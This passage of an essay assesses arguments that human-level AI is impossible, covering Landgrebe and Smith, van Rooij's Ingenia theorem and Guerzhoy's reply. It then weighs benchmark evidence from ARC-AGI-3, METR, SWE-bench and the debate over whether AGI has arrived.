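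Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite case with a gamble borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth across all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But over many rounds a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss turn 100 dollars into 90. The typical factor per round is therefore √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent.

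Suppose that everyone starts with 100 dollars. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36 dollars. The average is 110.25 dollars, but three players in four have lost money. After a hundred rounds, the average is about 13,000 dollars because a few players have made enormous fortunes, while the median player has 52 cents and only about one player in seven is ahead. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) explains that this kind of expected value corresponds to many people pooling and sharing their money. A large group that shared its money equally after every round would grow about 5 per cent richer each time, while most people playing alone would go broke.

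So past averages across a population can badly mislead someone about their own future. But the gamble is still easy to model. One coin and two numbers describe it completely, so we can calculate the exact odds of every result after any number of rounds.

Non-ergodicity and unpredictability are different. Suppose someone tosses a coin once and then writes down the result every day forever, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The average over time is 1 or 0 and the average across histories is ½, so the process is non-ergodic, yet after the first day anyone can predict the rest. Rolls of a die are ergodic, but nobody can predict the next one. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is a special case, and say that its simplicity does not carry over to real complex systems, which lack regularity, meaning recurrent patterns. In that case a model would be defeated by the lack of patterns, which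 does not follow from the definition of ergodicity. Human behaviour has many recurrent patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith grant that language models have captured one of them, mostly correct syntax.

### From ergodicity to impossibility

Their next step concerns machine learning. Developers train a program *f* on *n* examples, each with an input *xᵢ* and a correct answer *yᵢ*, and look for the *f* with the lowest average error,

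R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

where ℓ measures how wrong each answer is. They use this figure to estimate the error the program will make on cases it hasn't seen. The estimate is trustworthy if the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the situations it meets in use, a low training error guarantees nothing.

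Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are complex systems and therefore non-ergodic. They infer that nobody can take an adequate sample of the situations an AGI would face, so distribution shift will always occur. They conclude that a machine could never learn to handle novel situations, which is what they think intelligence consists of.

Non-ergodicity does not imply distribution shift. In Peters's gamble the odds of winning a round never change, so a program that learned them from the first thousand rounds would face the same odds in the next thousand. The world does change, however, and an AGI would certainly meet situations unlike its training data. The larger gap in the argument is that their mathematics shows only that good performance in training does not guarantee good performance under distribution shift, yet they conclude that good performance there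 is impossible. Many people who learned to drive in Leeds manage to drive safely in Naples, even though their training did not guarantee it.

The harm a shift does depends partly on its size. Let the error ℓ run from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for a useless one, and suppose that the probabilities the old and new distributions assign to any event differ by at most δ. Then the program's expected error can change by at most δ. Landgrebe and Smith's formula means only that the two distributions are not identical, which is compatible with a δ of one in a million.

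For large shifts there is no such reassurance, and the result depends on what the program has learned. A program that has learned the rule for long addition from three-digit numbers will also add ten-digit numbers correctly, but one that has memorised a table of three-digit sums will fail. Experiments are needed to find out which of these happens when developers train a real system.

Landgrebe and Smith do make a testable prediction. They expect that machines will not cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models process). Taken literally, this is already false, because chatbots cope with long messages, almost all of which are new. They must mean a deeper kind of novelty, and they need to explain how deep.

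Their argument about conversation has the same problem. According to Rapaport, they held in their 2022 book that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to reply appropriately throughout a conversation. He thinks ChatGPT arguably does reply appropriately, though without understanding. Landgrebe and Smith disagree. They point out that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy, so no training material could cover them. But Go has more possible positions than the observable universe has atoms, and AlphaGo played well in positions it had never encountered.

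Landgrebe and Smith are more careful about test scores. They cite audits that found faulty questions in well-known tests and signs that answers had leaked into the training data. They concede that this does not prove their thesis, since a flawed test leaves open whether a model has the ability. They also acknowledge that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent leaks. Their claim of impossibility therefore has to rest on their theoretical argument.

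### Their objections to simulating a brain

Landgrebe and Smith first object to the simulation argument by correctly pointing out that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem.

Landgrebe and Smith's second objection is that simulating a brain requires its governing equations and its starting state. They take the starting state to be the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure that, so people who work on brain emulation hope that a coarser description will do. But the objection is about what people can find out, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that simulating a brain could be possible in principle even if nobody ever obtains the model in practice. So although they call AGI mathematically impossible, they are disputing that people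 can achieve it, and their objection doesn't address whether it is physically possible.

Even as an objection about achievability, it assumes that engineers must copy a particular brain. Simon draws a comparison with hurricane models, which don't predict to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land but can produce storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. People who want to live on as software may need a model that precisely matches their own brain. Engineers building an AGI would need only a system with human-level intelligence, which wouldn't have to match any particular person.

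Landgrebe and Smith finally object that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce a single history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. This is true, but a person can't predict one either. If engineers connected an exact simulation to cameras and a robot body, it would react to surprises as the original person would, and an AGI only has to produce a single history of competent reactions.

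### Coping without a complete model

Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence. So at least one physical system copes with the environments that machines supposedly can't handle. Simon argues that people don't cope with the weather or the stock market either, if coping means doing as well as someone with an accurate model would, as hurricanes and crashes regularly show. If it means getting by with rough approximations, a machine could do that too. Computer models, for all their faults, are arguably the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes.

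Landgrebe and Smith reply that the argument Simon criticises is flawed but was never theirs, and that it can be repaired by no longer regarding the brain as a computer. They think the brain copes because it is a complex system, and that no machine can be one. Simon also doubts that machines can't be complex systems. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, patterns form and change in ways that arguably meet the definition of a complex system. Neural networks often get stuck in one region of possible settings during training, which is non-ergodic behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith respond that such programs only mimic some of the outputs of complex systems. But even they define AGI by its outputs, since their definition includes any machine that copes with the problems around human beings about as adequately as humans do.

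Rapaport criticises the argument on different grounds. He notes that saying mathematics "cannot" model complex systems could mean either that nobody knows how to do it now or that no method could ever exist. The book asserts the second and compares it with Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem. That proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book, only the failures of existing methods and the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come. Rapaport points out that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

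Rapaport also denies that an AGI needs a full model of the brain or of the world, since all models leave things out and people routinely act on partial ones. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport thinks it matters more whether they have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He compares the book's reasoning to insisting that only a ladder could reach the moon and that no ladder is long enough.

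Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never asked for perfection. They say that nobody understands even how a foraging parrot masters a new situation, so nobody can emulate its intelligence at any level of exactness. The correction is fair, since the standard in their book is prediction accurate enough for the task. But their reply relies on what people do not yet understand, which is the weaker of Rapaport's two meanings. It also assumes that engineers must understand a thing before they can build it. Landgrebe has himself compared the design of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to alchemy, because its developers tried out data and architectures until something worked, yet he considers the result a great achievement. Developers can evidently build a useful system without a theory that predicts how it will perform.

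The second edition of the book returns to Dreyfus's theme with new material on practical intelligence, which Landgrebe and Smith say works below the level of consciousness and underlies the rest of human intelligence. They claim that no training data for it could exist. Yet a robot can produce such data by trying things and recording what happens, much as AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. Nobody knows whether this would yield the full range of human skill, but that uncertainty does not show that it is impossible.

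Landgrebe and Smith argue more convincingly for a weaker conclusion, that nobody will be able to guarantee how a machine behaves in situations unlike its training. This is hardly reassuring, despite the phrase "without fear" in their book's subtitle, because an unreliable machine can still be powerful. Rapaport remarks that an AGI that misread an emergency or missed a pun might still rule the world. Fjelland, who endorses Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI, also thinks that computers may yet rule the world.

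## The argument that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that any machine could learn to handle situations unlike its training data. A group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij also thinks machine learning will fail but, unlike Landgrebe and Smith, accepts that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program with human-level intelligence could exist. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), the group argues that no one could feasibly find such a program by training on examples of human behaviour, even perfect ones, and offers a mathematical proof. The group concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks like a mind.

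They claim that the learning problem is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if they believe no algorithm solves all its cases in a feasible time as the cases grow. A running time usually counts as feasible if it grows like a fixed power of the case's size *n*, such as *n*² ("polynomial time"), and as infeasible if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. When *n* rises from 10 to 100, *n*² rises from 100 to 10,000, but 2ⁿ rises from about a thousand to about 10³⁰.

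### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples at will, each pairing a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a person might display in it. The examples contain no errors or bias. She may use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Strings of 0s and 1s encode the situations and behaviours, and *n* is the length of the string needed to describe a situation. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set that humans may display in situation *s*.

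Her problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is this:

- **Given:** a whole number *K* and a way of drawing examples from a distribution *D*.
- **Find:** a program of length at most *K* for an algorithm *A* that, with probability at least δ(*n*), satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

*K* is the memory she has for storing the program. The left side of the formula is the probability that *A* does something human-like in a situation drawn from *D*. On the right, |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the probability that a random choice would be human-like, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which *A* must beat that probability. Both δ(*n*) and ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*.

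Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set this bar very low. Suppose there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and that *n* is 100, ε(*n*) is 1/*n*² and δ(*n*) is 1/100. Then *A* has to be right only 50.01 per cent of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's method has to find such an *A* in only one attempt out of 100. The researchers reason that if even this is infeasible, building a human-like AI from messy real data must be harder still.

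### The Ingenia theorem

The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with human thought. Someone supplies a number *k* and a source of examples, each made of a string *x* of *n* bits and a single bit *y*. They promise that either some fast program of length at most *k* always predicts *y* from *x*, or no program of length at most *k*, fast or slow, is right with probability above ½ + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. For large *n*, that is barely better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true. This is intractable, which follows from a proof that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022.

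Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the human-like behaviour in it, set *K* equal to *k*, and run her method.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that no program beats chance.

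If no short program beats chance, her method cannot produce one, and the fresh examples will almost certainly reveal this. If a perfect program exists, each run has at least a δ(*n*) chance of finding a program that beats chance. If δ(*n*) is 1/100, the chance that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. Every step takes polynomial time, so the procedure would solve an intractable problem quickly. This is a contradiction, so no polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning exists, a result Van Rooij and colleagues call the Ingenia theorem.

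Like most results about intractability, the argument depends on a conjecture that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Roughly, the conjecture is that there are problems computers cannot solve quickly even though they can quickly check a solution (P ≠ NP).

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that existing AI systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. They argue that dividing the mind into separate abilities wouldn't help, because anyone who could learn the parts and join them quickly would have solved the intractable problem. They also hold that a system that seems very human-like has not faced hard enough tests. They can use that last claim to explain away almost any success, so their case depends mainly on whether the theorem is about human behaviour.

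### Hard cases and the cases that occur

A proof that a problem is intractable concerns its worst cases, and the cases people meet in practice may be easy. Suppose a bookkeeper has 100 unpaid invoices and wants to know which of them add up to a payment that has just arrived. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. The general problem, known as subset sum, is intractable if the usual conjecture holds.

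But if every invoice is for a whole number of dollars and none exceeds 10,000, no combination can total more than a million dollars. A program can go through the invoices one at a time and record every total it can reach so far. Many combinations share a total, and the program records each total only once, so it needs at most 100 × 1,000,000 steps, which takes a computer about a second. This method fails if the amounts have thirty digits, because there are then far too many possible totals to list. Cases like that make the general problem intractable, but they never arise in bookkeeping.

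Learning from people can likewise be easier than learning in general. Showing that Dr. Ingenia's task is infeasible requires showing that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

### Guerzhoy's reply

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof skips this step. Michael Guerzhoy is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and the journal that published the original paper also published his reply in 2026. He points out that *D* changes meaning partway through. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr. Ingenia, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, *D* comes from Perfect-vs-Chance and can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The paper's appendix therefore assumes a method that learns "regardless of the distribution *D*". But a method could work well on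 human behaviour and fail on the peculiar distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, in which case there would be no contradiction.

The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that looks learnable, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. Every such method fails on some distribution, but it doesn't follow that they all fail on the distribution of human behaviour.

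Guerzhoy tests the reasoning on tasks that machines have already learned. If "human-like AI" is replaced with "sorting the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, every step of the proof still follows, because no step uses any fact about people. Yet a neural network learned to classify those photographs well in 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that small cases may be solvable, and photographs of a fixed size might count as a small case, so Guerzhoy adds a task that stays easy at any size, which is deciding whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program only has to add up the pixel values and divide by the number of pixels. The proof's reasoning would make this task unlearnable too, so it must contain an error.

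Guerzhoy also rejects the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Dr. Ingenia's perfect data make her problem easier than a real engineer's, but her method must also work for any distribution, which makes the problem harder, possibly by much more than the perfect data make it easier.

Van Rooij has stressed that *D* isn't wholly arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this requirement excludes too little. A computer can quickly generate ungrammatical gibberish, or the output of a cryptographic function designed so that nobody can reverse it, and neither resembles ordinary human conduct. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) again call AI systems decoys and cite the 2024 theorem as the reason, so their claim is open to the same objection.

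### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy describes what a valid proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data would require. One requirement is a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, because nobody can derive a theorem about a distribution described only in words. The distribution is highly structured. Human chess moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and natural images have regularities that random pixels lack. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-level AI is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable.

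Anyone defining it would also have to choose between human-like and human-level. In AI-by-Learning, an answer is correct only if a human might have given it. By that standard, AlphaGo fails whenever it finds a winning move that no person would play. AGI defined by performance doesn't require imitation, so even a sound proof that machines can't imitate people would not show that they can't do people's work.

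Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes hard cases, since people can carry out algorithms, including ones for encryption. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads. They usually need pen and paper, and learning becomes easier if the training data include the written steps. If the data leave out a secret key, neither a learner nor another person could predict the result. A few hard cases also wouldn't be enough to save the proof, because the success condition averages over all situations, and *A* can do slightly better than chance overall by succeeding on the easy ones. Existing chatbots already seem to meet this condition, since their answers to questions are often sensible and a random string of characters almost never is. Van Rooij and colleagues could respond that the theorem concerns ever longer situations, but it doesn't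 specify the length at which the difficulty begins.

A repaired proof would also have to allow for inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learner that make it prefer some patterns over others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to natural images. At the extreme, a "learning method" could ignore its data and print a program for human-level intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that such a program exists and let Dr. Ingenia use any method, so for human behaviour alone her problem has a fast solution. Nobody knows that program, but a proof of worst-case hardness still cannot settle a single fixed case, because some method always has the answer built in. The open question is whether people can find a method with enough of the answer built in. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find suitable biases for AGI, but no one has proved that they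 can't.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from our own existence. If no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then either P = NP or Earth had exponentially good luck. Guerzhoy finds the first easier to believe. The argument works only against someone who thinks that every way of making a mind is intractable, since evolution didn't learn by copying examples of human behaviour. It also depends on the odds of evolution producing such beings, which the selection effect makes hard to estimate. Children are a closer comparison, since they learn to behave like the people around them from a limited sample, presumably because their brains start with suitable biases. So the learning problem is feasible for at least one kind of learner, and engineers would need to give a machine biases that serve the same purpose.

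### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner without biases would learn nothing. Averaged over all possible patterns, every learning method does equally well on inputs it hasn't seen. For example, there are four possible two-bit inputs. If the answer for each is 0 or 1, there are 16 possible patterns. A learner that has seen the answers for three inputs must guess the fourth, and two patterns fit what it has seen, one with a 0 there and one with a 1. Whatever rule it uses, its guess is right for 8 of the 16 patterns.

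The average gives equal weight to every pattern, and almost all patterns are random noise. There are 2^1,048,576 possible patterns for 20-bit inputs, but programs shorter than 1,000 bits can produce fewer than 2^1,000 of them. A learner that favors patterns with short descriptions will therefore fail on almost all possible patterns, but it can still do very well in a world with physical laws, grammar and habits.

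Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses the no-free-lunch result to deny that any system could be a general learner in an absolute sense. He argues that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. Suppose a system scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three tasks. Its average is 0.6 if the tasks are equally common, but 0.1 if only the third ever comes up. He proves that the lowest average over all possible mixtures of tasks is always the score on the worst task, so a system that does badly on even one task cannot have a high average on every mixture.

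He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mixture of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI. His proof doesn't support this, because it uses a change larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. A small change can disqualify only a system that was already close to the limit. If the definition tolerates failure on 5 per cent of tasks and a system fails on 1 per cent, shifting less than 4 per cent of the probability onto other tasks cannot push its failure rate above 5 per cent.

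Majumdar, like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, denies that human intelligence is truly general. On this view, a standard that ruled out machines for lacking true generality would also rule out people.

Majumdar's results limit what a definition of AGI can mean. Even if the definition covers only tasks that people do, whether a particular machine qualifies may depend on how much weight each task gets and how much computing the machine is allowed to use. Majumdar thinks "human-level" is too vague to settle these choices, since people differ and there is no agreed list of tasks. But some systems would clearly qualify despite the vagueness. A system that did the work of engineers, lawyers and nurses about as well as they do would have human-range competence under any reasonable weighting, and the no-free-lunch theorem gives no reason to think such a system is impossible. Majumdar says he isn't denying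 that systems are becoming more capable.

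## What the performance of AI systems to date shows

If an AI system succeeds at a task, the claim that no machine can do it is false. A failure is much less conclusive, because the next system may succeed. Even a long run of successes cannot prove that machines will eventually do nearly everything people can, because any test covers only a sample of tasks. How far the results generalise depends on whether the sample resembles the tasks left out and whether the system had already seen the answers.

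### Unfamiliar puzzles and research mathematics

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based computer games that are meant to be new to every player. They require no language or outside knowledge and come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. Scores depend on how few actions the player needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

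In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. The Standard harness, which produced the lower score, is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and compress long histories. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even with its reasoning setting turned off, so keeping track of the game seems to have mattered more than reasoning longer about each move.

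Many news reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the earlier model's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is with the 62.7 per cent Astra scored on that harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much retained reasoning and compression helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

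A person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter is arguably closer to human play than the Standard harness is. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage in the Standard harness too. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. The median came from tests on about 500 members of the public and counted only players who finished the level, so people who gave up did not make the median easier to beat. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. It still doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are far simpler than the real world.

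FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems. A revision in June 2026 fixed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September that Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the new version and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Fixing the errors can explain only part of that rise. But unlike many research questions, these problems have definite answers that a computer can check.

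### How long a task a model can complete

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure that puts very different models on one scale. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has each model attempt them. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time human experts take on tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

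METR gets the horizon by fitting a curve, which has this form:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)ᵇ.

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. *b* is therefore about 0.58, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third. If the same curve held at 95 per cent success, the horizon would be less than two minutes.

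For this reason, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, calls a 50 per cent success rate a low bar in his article *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He adds that the chart covers only software tasks and doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem. But the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time has been growing at a similar rate, so models are also becoming more reliable on tasks of a given length.

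Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the time horizon from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Such models solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remain that could show the limits of their ability. In January 2026, METR counted only 31 of its 228 tasks as taking people eight hours or longer. METR later put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

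The human times are uncertain too. In March 2026, METR estimated that correcting them could lower the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 per cent. Even a 60 per cent cut would leave Opus 4.6 with a horizon of nearly five hours, about 70 times GPT-4's.

A more serious problem is that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's list of limitations from January 2026 puts them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require looking at a computer screen than for software tasks, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* highlights other differences, which METR acknowledges, between METR's tasks and real work. A computer can score all of the tasks, none involves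 dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. So a horizon of 12 hours does not mean that a model can do half of the tasks that take an office worker a day and a half.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs, and developers long used it as a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems, 27.6 per cent of the test, that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the test's problems, and it concluded that the test no longer measured coding ability. Faulty checks lower a model's score and leaked problems raise it, so the score alone doesn't show whether it understates or overstates the model's ability.

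A test can leak even if its exact questions never appear in the training data. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies sometimes train models on material very similar to a test, and recommends rewording the questions to see whether a model still succeeds. A study of medical AI that Marcus cites found that models stayed accurate even when key inputs, such as scans, were missing, so they must have been relying on something else. The models also became unstable after small changes to the questions.

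Such audits, which Landgrebe and Smith cite in defence of their thesis, are a good reason to discount results from public tests. They are a weaker reason to discount results from ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for scoring, although companies can still practise on the public games.

### Research and everyday work

A more demanding test is to give work that no computer can grade to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task of many steps on its own. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished papers on AI to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. Two case studies can't establish a failure rate, but they show that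 an agent can do the technical work of research without producing research that experts accept.

METR found a similar weakness even where progress was easy to measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve a heavily optimised entry. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise.

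In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam writes that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks models can handle in real work are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. He also finds that the length of task models completed at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that agents still fail about one attempt in three.

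AI can nonetheless speed up research that people direct. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR review, published in November, of internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, used mostly to assist researchers. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also cautioned that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the gain.

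### The claim that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal *Nature* that AGI already exists. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Their argument, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes at length, runs roughly as follows:

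1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. People judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, and the same evidence should count for machines.
3. The best language models pass for human in conversation and perform at expert level in many fields.
4. Therefore these models have general intelligence.

Johnson, writing for the researchers' university, describes their evidence for line 3. In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a human in written conversation. In one such test, they took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Models have also performed at gold-medal level in academic olympiads and solved doctoral-level problems in several subjects. Chen and his colleagues don't require perfection or revolutionary discoveries for general intelligence, because few people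 would meet that standard.

The weak point is the step from line 3 to "almost all" in line 1, because evidence of broad ability in a person may not be sufficient evidence of it in a machine. Human abilities tend to occur together, so we can safely assume that someone who wins an olympiad medal can also learn a colleague's name and remember it next week. Machine abilities are less closely linked, and a model may do doctoral-level physics but forget everything from yesterday's conversation.

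The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related point in the comments on Daily Nous, that considering how a system came about is not bias. His main objection is that a large enough table listing the right reply to every possible message would pass any written test without being intelligent. Salvaggio (2026) similarly objects in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that the claim depends on functionalism, a theory that identifies minds by what they do. Like Searle's Chinese room, these objections don't show that a machine's performance falls short.

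Other critics accuse the four of changing their definition. The philosopher Daniel Story notes that they start with the tasks humans can do but then dismiss the requirement of a body as "anthropocentric bias", even though controlling a body is arguably one of those tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes them for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus also replied in *Nature*, and Marcus published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in new situations, and that test scores are poor evidence of it. In one comparison they cite, language models and people often agreed on whether a news source was reliable, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident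 answers. This objection does concern performance, since answering confidently without evidence is worse than withholding judgement.

### A definition with a score

Hendrycks and colleagues, a group of 33 that includes Marcus, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They follow a leading theory of human intelligence in dividing cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 points for reasoning about new problems. It got only 4 for visual processing, 3 for speed, and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. As of August 2026, the definition's website listed scores only for these two models.

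The total depends heavily on how one combines the ability scores. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could be generally intelligent, however well it did elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the plain average for this reason. If one multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, for example, GPT-5 would get zero because at least one of its scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system scoring 90 per cent with no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

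Chen et al. and Hendrycks et al. broadly agree about what language models can do. They disagree about whether the models are AGI because Chen et al. ask for the kind of broad competence they credit to individual people, while Hendrycks et al. require every major ability. ARC Prize instead defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Three other families did not, and the result under an economic definition was unclear without evidence that machines were replacing workers.

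If AGI means performing about as well as humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, GPT-5 was not an AGI. Much human work depends on remembering what happened last month. Later models are more capable, but without new scores on all ten abilities, nobody can say how much of the gap with humans they have closed.

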